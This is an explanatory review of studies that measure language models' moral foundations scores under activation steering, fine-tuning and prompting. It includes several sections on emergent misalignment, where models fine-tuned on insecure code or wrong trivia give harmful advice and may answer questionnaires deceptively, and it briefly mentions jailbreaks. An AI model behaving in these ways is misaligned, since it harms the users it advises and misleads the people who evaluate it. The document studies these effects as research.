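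Political views did not shift as predicted. Four models became more liberal, six became more conservative, and four did not change. In their main text, Yu and colleagues nevertheless write that steering recovered the known link between binding values and conservatism. In the appendix, they call the result weaker and attribute it to the noise of a single question and to post-training that discourages models from stating political views. Post-training might explain the four models that did not change, all of which are instruction-tuned, but it can't explain why the base versions of Llama-3.1 moved in the wrong direction. Sampling noise can't explain that either, because the scores come directly from token probabilities and would be the same in every run.

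### Moral judgment or judgment in general?

A direction could change moral ratings by acting on something broader, such as how favourably a model evaluates anything. Liga, Yu and Magnini (2026), in *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, tested this with 227 pairs of short phrases. Some pairs differed morally, such as comforting or mocking a crying child. Others differed in prudence, manners, artistic quality or the use of evidence. The rest contrasted better and worse things or situations that did not involve anyone's conduct. Five people who did not know the study's purpose confirmed which pairs were moral.

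The researchers completed each phrase with "is morally" or just "is" and measured whether 14 open models preferred a favourable or an unfavourable next word. Adding a single direction at the last token of the prompt moved moral judgments, other judgments of conduct and descriptive judgments alike in all 14 models. Attention heads bring in information from earlier words, and the heads that mattered most for moral judgments accounted for just as large a share of the effect on judgments of manners or prudence. Sparse features that seemed to be moral responded mostly to the word "morally" in the prompt.

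The models represented the difference between moral and other standards. In eight models, the team removed or exchanged a direction linked to moral words. In seven of them, this weakened the preference for the better version of a moral pair by 2 to 11 percent and affected the other pairs less. The models therefore seem to have a specifically moral component, but it is small compared with the component that all evaluations share.

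Yu and colleagues partly guarded against this problem by comparing moral violations with violations of social norms. Both sets of scenarios describe someone breaking a rule, so subtracting one from the other should largely cancel a general reaction to rule-breaking. But moral violations are also more serious than breaches of etiquette, and the subtraction would not remove a direction for seriousness. Liga and colleagues' result shows that a moral effect must be tested on non-moral judgments before it can be called specifically moral. It does not show that the MFQ-2 shifts are general, because they measured the choice between words such as "justified" and "wrong", not questionnaire ratings.

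### Virtue, vice and generated text

For the MFQ-2 results, Yu and colleagues measured the probability of a digit, not text that a steered model wrote, yet they describe the shifts as changes in moral behaviour. A model whose care score rises by 0.28 might give the same advice as before. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test for side effects such as changes in refusals, bias or toxicity.

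Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, steered models from the Llama 3.1 family and did examine what they wrote. They also built their directions differently. Instead of comparing one foundation with social norms, they compared the virtuous and vicious sides of the same foundation:

$$V_f = \overline{h}_{f,\text{virtue}} - \overline{h}_{f,\text{vice}}$$

One of the sentence pairs for care describes someone at an animal shelter who either volunteers to help or ignores the animals. This contrast is closer to what people mean by caring more, since the two sentences share a topic and differ only in the person's conduct. However, each sentence contains a word from a published list of moral terms, such as "compassion" or "apathy". The directions may therefore reflect those words, or a general contrast between good and bad, as well as the foundation.

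Hu and colleagues used the directions to make models safer. In their method, a probe estimates the probability *P*ₓ that the model's current activations express a violation of foundation *f*. The method adds that foundation's direction only if the probability exceeds a threshold τ, and adds more of it the further the probability rises above the threshold:

$$h' = h + \sum_f \alpha_f V_f, \qquad \alpha_f = \lambda \max(0,\; P_f - \tau)$$

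Here *P*ₓ is written *P*_f, and λ sets the overall strength. They report fewer successful jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and fewer refusals of harmless requests than with standard methods. The probe behind these results was only moderately accurate. At its best layer, it identified the correct one of ten categories (a virtue and a vice for each foundation) 65.6 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for guessing.

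These results are evidence of changes in what models write, which the questionnaire studies lack. But they don't show that each foundation moved as intended, because the method adds together several directions that all point from vice to virtue, and a general direction for avoiding harm might produce the same gains in safety. To connect the two kinds of evidence, researchers would have to steer one foundation at a time, give the model the MFQ-2, and have people judge its advice on dilemmas without knowing which direction was used.

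Directions may also depend on the language of the examples. Hu and colleagues trained separate probes on English and Chinese sentences and tested each in the other language. For care, the English probe was 28 percentage points less accurate on Chinese text than the Chinese probe was on English text. For the virtuous side of purity, the English probe was 30 points more accurate. The researchers attribute these gaps to cultural differences, such as the breadth of the Confucian idea of benevolence, but differences between the two sets of sentences could also have caused them. Either way, a direction built from English vignettes may have a weaker effect on a questionnaire in Chinese.

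### Steering personality

Similar experiments on personality traits suggest that the effect of moral steering may depend on what else is in the prompt. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) had Llama 3.3 70B play characters with known scores on the Big Five, the five broad traits psychologists most often use to describe personality, and found directions in its activations that predicted those scores. Adding a direction shifted the model's answers to personality items, but other context in the prompt could easily override the effect. The prompts in the moral experiments contained little besides the questionnaire item, so a care direction that adds 0.28 points there might add much less after a page of conversation or a persona description.

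Personality directions may also overlap. The five directions in that study were nearly at right angles, so steering one trait should have had little effect on the others. But *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites work by Bhandari and colleagues in which the directions for the Big Five depended on one another. The overlap may vary with the model and the method, as it does for moral foundations.

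Personality steering could also provide the control that the moral experiments lack. Agreeableness includes compassion, and people with more empathy have higher care scores, so steering a model towards agreeableness should raise its care score more than its authority score. Steering it towards extraversion should have little effect on either score. If extraversion raised the care score as much as the care direction does, the increase would be an effect of steering in general rather than of the care direction's moral content.

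## Do the scores move when the model is fine-tuned?

Fine-tuning can move a model's foundation scores by more than two points, even when the training examples have nothing to do with morality. After training on insecure code, GPT-4o's purity score on the MFQ-30 rose from 1.83 to 4.52. Its loyalty and authority scores also rose to almost 5, so the model had probably become more inclined to give high ratings to everything. Training a model directly on survey answers about values has a more specific effect. In one experiment, it also changed how models judged everyday disputes for most of the values tested.

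### Insecure code and a benign control

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment.

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, examined how the same training affects answers on the MFQ-30. Both had worked on the study that introduced moral robustness (*R*, consistency within a persona) and moral susceptibility (*S*, the spread between personas), and they reused its 100 personas, ten repetitions and temperature of 0.1. They tested the original versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, Qwen3-235B and Qwen3.5, along with a version of each fine-tuned on insecure code and a benign control fine-tuned in the same way on secure code. To confirm that the insecure versions were misaligned, they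 asked eight open-ended questions and had GPT-4o score the replies.

Fine-tuning pushed answers towards the ends of the scale. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 in 19 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code. Slightly more than half of the increase therefore also appeared in the benign control, the model trained on secure code. Without that control, researchers would have attributed the whole increase to the harmful content.

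On average, fine-tuning on insecure code raised *S* by 70 percent and lowered *R* by 75 percent. The benign control lowered *R* by 60 percent. The table shows the results for three of the four model families.

| | *S*, original | *S*, secure code | *S*, insecure code | *R*, original | *R*, secure code | *R*, insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 1.13 | 14.5 | 6.7 | 4.9 |
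| GPT-4o | 0.79 | 0.72 | 1.68 | 9.8 | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.44 | 20.8 | 4.7 | 2.5 |

The rise in *S* is specific to the harmful training, since training on secure code left *S* about the same or lowered it. All three insecure versions in the table also score above 1.04, the highest *S* among the 15 models in the earlier study.

The fall in *R* is harder to interpret, because falls of 60 and 75 percent differ more than they appear to. A 60 percent fall means that the average standard deviation of repeated answers becomes 2.5 times as large, and a 75 percent fall means that it becomes four times as large. Measured by that standard deviation, the benign control accounts for about a third of the lost consistency in GPT-4o, just under half in Qwen3 and three fifths in GPT-4.1. The harmful content accounts for the rest, provided that the two training runs had no other important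 differences.

The foundations did not all lose consistency for the same reason. The table gives GPT-4o's *R* for each one.

| GPT-4o | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 11.6 | 10.4 | 9.5 | 10.3 | 7.8 |
| Secure code | 13.7 | 11.7 | 4.8 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Insecure code | 3.1 | 2.3 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |

Fine-tuning on secure code was enough to cause most of the loss on the binding foundations, but it caused none on care and fairness, where only insecure code made the answers erratic. GPT-4.1 did not show the same contrast, since its *R* was still about 18 for both care and fairness after fine-tuning on insecure code.

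The insecure GPT-4o also often failed to follow the answer format. Costa and Vicente asked for a single token and repeated the request if the reply was not a digit from 0 to 5. Most versions almost never failed, but this one failed 0.54 times for every rating it gave, or about once in every three attempts. Its results therefore cover only the attempts that produced a rating.

### How polarized answers can leave the mean unchanged

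A foundation's mean score can stay the same even when the answers behind it change completely. In the invented example below, four personas each rate one authority item four times. The second column shows the answers before fine-tuning, and the other three show possible answers afterward.

| Persona | Before | Personas move apart | Each persona wavers | Everyone gives the top rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
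| Nurse | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 0, 5, 0, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Army veteran | 3, 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 0, 5, 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Punk musician | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Software developer | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 5, 0, 0, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| **Mean** | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| **Answers of 0 or 5** | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Spread between personas (*S*)** | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0 |
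| **Average spread within a persona (1/*R*)** | 0 | 0 | 2.5 | 0 |

The mean is 2.5 before fine-tuning and in two of the three outcomes, so a researcher who compared only foundation scores would see no change in those two. The share of answers at the ends of the scale changes in all three but does not show which outcome occurred. *S* and the spread within personas distinguish the two polarized outcomes.

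The insecure GPT-4o comes closest to the outcome in which the personas move apart. Its *S* is 1.68, about two thirds of the scale's maximum of 2.5, while its average spread within a persona is only about 0.33. Most of its extreme answers therefore depend on which persona it is playing, and it gives them fairly consistently.

### Does the model lose its grasp of characters?

Costa and Vicente propose that fine-tuning on insecure code damages a model's ability to represent characters and keep them distinct, which they call persona-model collapse. They contrast this with persona reweighting, in which harmful training leaves that ability intact but makes the model play a darker character by default. They accept that both could happen at once.

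The fall in *R* fits the idea of collapse, since a model that represents a character poorly should play it less consistently. The rise in *S* fits less well, because if the persona description had less influence on the answers, different characters should give more similar ratings and *S* should fall. Costa and Vicente interpret the rise as a loss of control over how characters differ. But the model may still represent the characters well and exaggerate the differences between them in its answers. For example, a football fan's rating of loyalty might rise from 4 to 5 while a statistician's falls from 2 to 0.

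Correlating the personas' average ratings before and after fine-tuning would help separate these explanations. If the football fan still scores above the statistician, and the traditionalist still has the highest purity score, the model still distinguishes the characters as it did before but has changed how it uses the scale. If the order is scrambled, the model has lost some of those distinctions.

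### High scores on every foundation

Costa and Vicente also gave the models the questionnaire without a persona. The first three rows of the table show GPT-4o's profiles. The last row shows the original GPT-4o's average scores when it played eight villains, including a vindictive gossip columnist and a prison guard who believes only suffering controls people.

| GPT-4o | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
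|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.42 | 4.28 | 2.38 | 2.35 | 1.83 |
| Secure code | 4.68 | 4.85 | 2.55 | 2.43 | 1.33 |
| Insecure code | 4.20 | 5.00 | 4.67 | 5.00 | 4.52 |
| Original, playing villains | 0.95 | 1.00 | 3.77 | 4.22 | 3.17 |

After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4o gave high ratings on every moral foundation. Because the model also gives harmful advice, a general tendency to choose high ratings explains this profile better than strong moral concerns of every kind, including traditionalist ones. GPT-4.1 changed in much the same way and Qwen3 to a lesser degree, while Qwen3.5 kept a lower purity score. Fine-tuning on secure code did not change the general shape of GPT-4o's profile, so training on code in general did not cause this model's high ratings on the binding foundations.

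Care was the only one of GPT-4o's five scores to fall, possibly because of one item. After fine-tuning on insecure code, GPT-4.1 scored 4.17 on care in every repetition. Five ratings of 5 and one of 0 would give that score, and the 0 would most likely be for the statement that killing a human being is never right.

The villains' profile is evidence against the simplest form of reweighting. If training on insecure code had made the model play a cruel character, its care and fairness scores should have collapsed as the villains' scores did. But most of the eight villains are open about their cruelty, whereas a deceptive character would claim to care about everyone. The training may have taught something closer to deception, since the model gave flawed code to people who asked for help. Adding a charming fraudster to the villains would test this.

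The MFQ-30's two attention checks could also help distinguish indiscriminate high ratings from lies meant to look virtuous. A model that rates being good at math as highly relevant to right and wrong is giving high ratings regardless of content, since that answer would not make it look virtuous.

### The excluded model, and checks on other explanations

An earlier version of the paper included DeepSeek-V3.1 instead of Qwen3.5 and reported smaller average effects: a 55 percent rise in *S* and a 65 percent fall in *R*. Costa and Vicente later moved DeepSeek to an appendix because fine-tuning on either kind of code had damaged it. It answered most of the open-ended questions with code, and only 18 of the insecure version's 240 replies could be scored. Its coherence score, out of 100, fell from 96.0 to 28.1 after fine-tuning on secure code and to 7.4 after fine-tuning on insecure code.

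Their reason for leaving out DeepSeek is sensible, although they decided after seeing the results. Adding it to the current four models would lower the average rise in *S* from 70 to about 58 percent. DeepSeek's *R* fell by about 35 percent after either kind of code, so the harmful content made no difference to this model's consistency.

The DeepSeek results also show a weakness of *S* as a warning sign. Three quarters of the insecure version's ratings were 5, compared with 32 percent for the original, yet *S* rose only from 0.79 to 0.88. When nearly every character gives the same rating, *S* has little difference between characters to measure, as in the last column of the invented example. A model that answers 5 to everything has an *S* of zero, so researchers should check the distribution of ratings before they interpret *S*.

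Costa and Vicente extended their experiment to other harmful datasets, to a 44-item Big Five questionnaire, and to tests of general ability. They trained on the additional datasets with a lower learning rate and larger batches, so differences in effect between these and the original dataset may reflect the training settings rather than the content. The Big Five questionnaire is useful alongside the MFQ-30 because it has reverse-scored items, so a model that agreed with everything would get middling trait scores instead of high ones.

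Fine-tuning may simply have made the models worse at answering questions. To test for this, Costa and Vicente used repeated runs of the MMLU knowledge test and a lookup task that requires a model to follow instructions. The lookup task is more relevant because a model can retain its knowledge but stop choosing numbers based on the instructions.

### Is susceptibility fixed in pre-training?

Fine-tuning GPT-4o for one pass through a set of coding examples more than doubled its *S*, so training after pre-training can change susceptibility a great deal. This rules out a strong version of the claim by Costa and colleagues that susceptibility comes mainly from pre-training.

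Costa and Vicente keep the original claim and conclude that harmful fine-tuning alters something that pre-training had shaped. The benign control gives them some support. In the three families in the table, secure code lowered *R* by 43 to 77 percent but changed *S* by no more than 20 percent, so ordinary fine-tuning seems to affect consistency more than susceptibility.

Even a 20 percent drop is large compared with the differences between models. Harmless fine-tuning on secure code lowered GPT-4.1's *S* from 0.82 to 0.66. In the earlier study, 13 of the 15 models fell between 0.66 and 0.83, so this drop spans nearly their whole range.

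### Wrong trivia answers on the MFQ-2

In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) used the newer questionnaire and also tested whether further training reverses the changes. They fine-tuned three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 trivia questions with wrong answers or 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. They then trained the same models again on correct answers or secure code, which they call realignment.

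Both kinds of harmful training made the models' replies more harmful. GPT-4.1 rated their most harmful replies to provocative prompts on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after training on wrong trivia and to 0.39 after training on insecure code. Realignment reduced these averages to 0.43 and 0.24, working well for the full-size model but poorly for the smaller ones.

The published MFQ-2 scores run from −0.5 to +0.5, and their sign is easy to misread. Vaugrante and colleagues define −0.5 as the side of each foundation that the original models preferred when they described themselves, and +0.5 as the opposite side. On average, the original models described themselves as closer to care than to harm, closer to equality than to inequality, and likewise for the other foundations, though only barely for authority. A score of −0.5 should therefore mean full agreement with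 a foundation's items, or a rating of 5. The care scores fit this reading, because the full-size GPT-4.1 scored −0.50 without any variation, as it would if it rated every care item 5. A published score *s* then corresponds to a rating of

$$r = 3 - 4s$$

The table gives the averages for the three model sizes, converted to the usual 1 to 5 scale in this way.

| | Care | Equality | Proportionality | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
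|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.7 | 2.6 | 4.3 | 3.8 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| Wrong trivia | 2.4 | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| Wrong trivia, then correct trivia | 4.9 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Insecure code | 4.5 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 | 3.8 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 4.5 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2.6 |

Fine-tuning on insecure code raised the two lowest scores, equality and purity, by more than a point and left all the scores nearly equal. Vaugrante and colleagues call their results for the code models inconsistent and attribute the inconsistency to ambiguous questionnaire items. The results make more sense given that Costa and Vicente found high ratings on all five foundations after the same kind of training.

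A separate measure in the same study supports this interpretation. Vaugrante and colleagues also asked the models to place themselves between the two sides of each foundation, such as care and harm, and varied the order or wording so that a habit of agreeing would not favour either side. On this measure, the code-trained models' average score moved from −0.32 to −0.03, which is almost neutral. On the MFQ-2, where agreement always raises the score, their average score moved the other way, from −0.17 to −0.29. A real increase in moral concern should have moved both scores in the same direction.

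Training on wrong trivia answers had a different effect, which is only partly visible in the averages. In the full-size GPT-4.1, care fell from 5.0 to 2.0, proportionality from 4.4 to 2.0 and authority from 4.2 to 2.0, while equality rose from 2.1 to 4.3 and purity from 2.1 to 3.9, nearly reversing the profile. The training may have taught this model to give the opposite of its usual answer, even on a questionnaire with no correct answers. The two smaller models gave all six foundations similar scores, a little below the middle of the scale.

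That possibility also affects the study's main conclusion that misaligned models can recognize and report their own harmfulness. A model that had learned to answer falsely would call itself harmful even if it were harmless. The code-trained models are better evidence for self-awareness because nobody trained them to answer questions wrongly. They too described themselves as more harmful than the original models did, but less harmful than the trivia models did.

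### Did realignment restore the scores?

Realignment on correct trivia restored some scores but not the whole profile. The average care score returned to slightly above its original level. Equality and purity, which had risen after fine-tuning on wrong answers, rose further and ended almost a point above where they began. In the published units, the average over all foundations was −0.17 originally, +0.09 after the wrong answers and −0.30 after realignment.

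Fine-tuning on wrong trivia moved scores an average of 1.4 points per foundation from the original, and training on correct trivia afterward reduced the gap to 0.5. Insecure code created a gap of 0.6, which secure code reduced to 0.3. These figures understate the changes in individual models because they compare averages over three model sizes.

The middle-sized model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored between 4.6 and 5.0 on all six foundations after fine-tuning on correct trivia. This flat profile resembles that of models trained on insecure code, but it was even more pronounced than in those models, although GPT-4.1 mini's latest training data was entirely accurate. The model was still fairly harmful, at 0.52 compared with 0.08 originally, so the flat profile may reflect remaining misalignment. It may also be a side effect of repeated training on short factual answers. Fine-tuning an original model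 on correct trivia alone would help to distinguish these explanations. The realigned models can't serve as that control because they had all gone through the harmful training first.

### Training on answers to a values survey

All these changes were side effects. Developers might also want to change a model's values on purpose, and a survey provides ready-made training material. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tried this with Schwartz's ten basic values, which include benevolence, security and conformity. They tested whether a model's judgments change when its survey answers do, which also matters for moral foundations questionnaires, although the study did not use one.

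The researchers combined 594 statements about the ten values with question templates to make 16,000 survey questions. They recorded each model's usual rating of every statement, from 1 to 6. They then changed all the ratings for one value to 1, kept the usual ratings for the other nine, and fine-tuned the model on the result. They repeated this for each value in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B. As a control, they fine-tuned each model on its own unchanged ratings. This control is stricter than using secure code, because the questions are identical and only the ratings for one value differ.

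On statements the models had not seen in training, ratings for the chosen value fell by an average of 2.3 to 2.6 points. Ratings for the other values changed by 0.2 to 0.6 points, so the training was fairly selective. Tests of general knowledge and arithmetic showed no severe loss of ability.

To test moral judgment, Nie and colleagues used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled each post with the value most at stake and the verdicts it would get from people who hold that value strongly and from people who hold it weakly. In one example, the poster has recent debts and refuses a friend a large loan. Someone who values security highly would side with the poster, while someone who values it less would side with the friend. Two people checked 290 of the labels and gave them average marks above 4 out of 5.

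Nie and colleagues compared the probabilities of three verdicts (in the wrong, not in the wrong, neutral) with those of the control model and combined the changes into one number:

$$\text{gain} = \Delta p_{\text{low}} - \Delta p_{\text{high}} + 0.5\,\Delta p_{\text{other}}$$

Here *p*_low is the probability of the verdict expected from people who hold the value weakly, *p*_high is the probability of the verdict expected from people who hold it strongly, and *p*_other is the probability of the remaining verdict. If 10 percentage points of probability move from the "high" verdict to the "low" one, the gain is 20. The table gives the average gain for the seven values with enough posts.

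| Value lowered in training | Posts | Falcon3 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 500 | 12.5 | 25.6 | 8.7 |
| Achievement | 95 | 13.7 | 19.2 | 39.6 |
| Power | 243 | −0.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| Security | 500 | 10.6 | 12.4 | 60.7 |
| Conformity | 500 | −3.6 | −2.4 | −3.0 |
| Benevolence | 500 | 3.5 | 9.0 | 14.0 |
| Universalism | 500 | 3.6 | 8.2 | 14.6 |
| Weighted average | | 5.1 | 10.6 | 18.5 |

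Five of the seven values produced a significant gain in all three models, power did so only in Llama, and conformity did so in none. Qwen3's gain on security was 60.7, which accounts for more than half of its average gain. Without security, that average would be 9.5. If the "low" verdict on security posts is usually that the writer was in the wrong, a model that had merely become harsher would also show a large gain. Researchers could measure how much of the 60.7 is specific to security by having a model trained to devalue something else judge the same posts.

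The same method had less effect in the other direction. When the researchers trained models to rate a value at 6, the average shift was 0.6 to 3.6, probably because most ratings were already high. For comparison, they tried activation steering and direct preference optimization, which trains a model to prefer one of two texts. With either method, the average shift was close to zero or in the wrong direction.

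### Why conformity did not carry over

The models learned to rate conformity lower but did not judge disputes differently, so a large change in survey scores can occur without a change in judgment. Nie and colleagues suspected that the wording of the statements was responsible, because those about conformity mostly described restraint, such as following rules, while those about self-direction or benevolence more often described taking action.

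They had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements in more active terms without changing the value they expressed. With the new statements, the gain rose from −3.6 to 3.6 in Falcon3, from −2.4 to 2.8 in Llama and from −3.0 to 2.0 in Qwen3. They also rewrote the statements for self-direction, benevolence and universalism to sound more like rules or states, and the gain fell in every model. Qwen3's gain on universalism fell from 14.6 to −11.8.

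Several authority and purity items express obedience or restraint, so fine-tuning a model on them might change its questionnaire score more readily than its advice. Training on the care items about compassion might carry over better to its advice.

The experiment also partly tests the defence that questionnaire scores can track changes in one model even if they compare different models poorly. The survey ratings and the judgments moved together in most cases, as the defence requires. But the researchers produced the change by training on survey answers, while ordinary updates use other training data. Fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, raises authority and purity scores, but we can't infer from Nie and colleagues' results that such a model would give more deferential advice.

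Nie and colleagues also tested some of the models in *MACHIAVELLI*, a set of text-based games in which a player earns points and can behave unethically. Models trained to value achievement less scored 3 to 10 points lower, depending on the model, and committed slightly fewer violations. Training models to value power less had no consistent effect. The researchers explain that their statements about power described legitimate influence and wealth, while the games counted harmful power-seeking.

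### Personality prompts and localized edits

*Personality-based alignment of large language models and its impact on moral judgment* (Li, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) used prompts rather than training. The prompts told GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Chinese model ERNIE 3.5 to act as characters with certain traits. Prompts for high honesty-humility, agreeableness or conscientiousness made the models less likely to choose the utilitarian option in moral dilemmas. This is an effect of prompted personas, and fine-tuning might act differently.

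Localized editing changes far fewer weights than ordinary fine-tuning usually does. ROME, for instance, alters one layer so that the model gives a new answer about a single fact, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. MEMIT spreads the changes over several layers and can alter thousands of facts at once. Nie and colleagues mention model editing as another way to control behaviour but did not test it. The fine-tuning results are a poor guide to the effects of editing, because training on hundreds or thousands of examples can change how a model answers questions in general, while a single edit may not.

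Giving a model a moral questionnaire before and after an edit would be a demanding test of how localized the edit is. Editing a model to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome should not change how it rates chastity or cruelty, so any reliable change in its foundation scores would be a side effect. If researchers instead edited a morally relevant belief, such as whether an animal can feel pain, they would expect the care score to move. The natural control would be an edit of the same size to an unrelated fact, which would show how much of the movement came from editing itself.

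## How can a real shift after an edit be told from noise?

A change in a foundation score is good evidence of a real shift if it is larger than the changes that harmless training of the same kind produces and holds across several wordings of the questionnaire. Repeating one wording many times can't establish either condition, because it measures only sampling noise, which for some models is the smallest source of error in the comparison.

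Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on legal advice without intending to change its answers about authority, and its authority score on the MFQ-30 rises by 0.2 points. The developer would need to know whether the rise was a real shift or noise. The same question would arise after a localized edit to a single fact.

### Sampling noise

A foundation score is the average of six items. If the developer asks each item ten times, and the ratings of an item have a typical standard deviation of σ̄, the standard errors of one score and of the difference between two versions are

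$$SE_{\text{score}} = \frac{\bar\sigma}{\sqrt{6 \times 10}}, \qquad SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{2}\;SE_{\text{score}}$$

Moral robustness, *R*, is the inverse of σ̄, so Costa and colleagues' results give rough values for a very inconsistent model and a very consistent one.

| | *R* = 3.3 | *R* = 108 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of a repeated answer | 0.30 | 0.009 |
| Standard error of a foundation score | 0.039 | 0.0012 |
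| Standard error of the difference between two versions | 0.055 | 0.0017 |
| Smallest shift that the test would usually detect | 0.15 | 0.005 |

The last row uses the rule that a test at the usual 5 percent level has an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift of 2.8 standard errors. The rule comes from *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026), which measured how two small open models changed after fine-tuning on harmful or correct advice.

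The figures are only illustrative, because Costa and colleagues measured *R* while the models played personas, and answers without a persona may vary by a different amount. The formula also assumes that all six items vary equally. If one item accounted for all the variation in the inconsistent model's answers, the standard error of the score would more than double, to about 0.10.

By this calculation, a rise of 0.2 would be clear in either model, and a rise of 0.01 would be clear in the consistent one. But part of that consistency comes from the low temperature of 0.1. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model has an 80 percent chance of answering 4 and otherwise answers 3, and an edit lowers that chance to 65 percent. The expected rating at that temperature falls by 0.15. At 0.1, both versions answer 4 at least 99.8 percent of the time, so the change is barely detectable. If the edit lowered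 the chance to 45 percent instead, most answers at 0.1 would switch from 4 to 3. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends using token probabilities where they are available and advises against changing the temperature to reduce variance.

### Variation between wordings

*R* leaves out the effect of a question's wording. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) makes this point about repeated scores from models that grade text.

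*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ordinary standard errors with ones that also accounted for prompt phrasing and the choice of judging model. In applications to safety and ideology, the ordinary ones were 53 to 70 percent smaller. In another dataset, collecting more data made the ordinary confidence intervals narrower, so they contained the true value less often.

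Some of this error cancels in a before-and-after comparison. If reversing the scale lowers the care score by 0.6 in both versions, the difference between them stays the same. The remaining error comes from wordings that affect the two versions differently. Let ω be the standard deviation of the before-and-after difference from one wording to another, *W* the number of wordings and *n* the number of repetitions. Then

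$$SE_{\text{diff}} = \sqrt{\frac{\omega^2}{W} + \frac{2\bar\sigma^2}{6Wn}}$$

The table shows the result for an invented ω of 0.20.

| | *R* = 3.3 | *R* = 108 |
|---|---|---|
| One wording, 10 repetitions | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| One wording, 1,000 repetitions | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Eight wordings, 10 repetitions | 0.07 | 0.07 |

The consistent model's advantage has almost disappeared. Repeating one wording a thousand times barely reduces the error, while using eight wordings cuts it to about a third. The developer could get eight versions by writing each item four ways and using each with the scale in both directions. If all the items share one prompt, their order should vary too, because a change of order moved the care score by 0.46 in the test by Lee and colleagues.

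Three wordings are probably too few, since *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* finds that they give only an imprecise estimate of the variation due to phrasing. *The Moving Target*, an audit of successive generations of four families of open chat models, used three prompt templates for each of five benchmarks. It found much more change between generations than chance would produce, but it estimated chance by assuming that the answers were independent.

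Answers to different wordings of the same item are correlated. Kaplan had a separate language model write six paraphrases of most questions and treated the question, not the paraphrase, as the unit of analysis. The correlation between paraphrases multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Thirty items in eight wordings therefore provide much less evidence than 240 separate items.

The program that extracts the ratings must also stay the same. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), changing the rule for extracting answers raised one model's accuracy on a mathematics test from 0.232 to 0.566, although the model's output was identical.

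### Controls and repeated training

Before comparing two versions, the developer should test the unchanged original more than once to establish reliability. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) counts drift after model updates as a threat to reliability, but here that drift is what the developer wants to detect. Kaplan asked 40 combinations of model and settings every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the 95 percent interval for the difference between the two sets of answers excluded zero in two of the 40, which is what chance would give. However, readings of an unmodified model varied by up to about 3 percentage points between servers, so both versions should run on the same setup.

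This check does not account for changes that training can cause whatever the data. After training on secure code, GPT-4o's purity score fell from 1.83 to 1.33. That fall is about 19 standard errors if only sampling noise is counted, using the *R* of the two versions. The developer in the example therefore needs a benign control, such as a copy of the model fine-tuned in the same way on cooking advice.

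A control model has to be trained with the same settings as the edited model. In Costa and Vicente's experiments, training on correct medical advice lowered *R* by 26 percent, compared with 60 percent for secure code, but the training settings also differed, so the gap can't be attributed to the data alone.

More than one control is needed because two training runs on the same data can differ. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) trained one model design twice with different random seeds and found a statistically significant difference in performance. The table shows invented changes in the authority score from the original model for five runs of each kind.

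| Training run | Legal advice | Cooking advice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.30 | +0.05 |
| 2 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| 3 | +0.45 | +0.10 |
| 4 | +0.20 | −0.05 |
| 5 | +0.35 | +0.15 |
| **Average** | +0.28 | +0.09 |

Legal advice raised the score by 0.19 more than cooking advice did. The standard error, calculated from the spread between runs, is 0.074, and the 95 percent interval is 0.02 to 0.36. This is modest evidence that the legal content matters. With only one run of each, the developer could have found a difference of −0.10 (run 2) or +0.35 (run 3), and either would have looked convincing because of sampling noise.

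With a large model, five runs take a lot of computation, but a localized edit takes far less. For a single-fact edit, the developer could make dozens of edits to unrelated facts and check whether the change in question falls outside the range those edits usually produce.

### Changes in single items

Both versions answer the same items, so the developer can subtract one version's rating from the other's on each item. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard error for such paired data as the standard deviation of the differences divided by the square root of the number of items. The changes below are invented and assume a model with almost no sampling noise.

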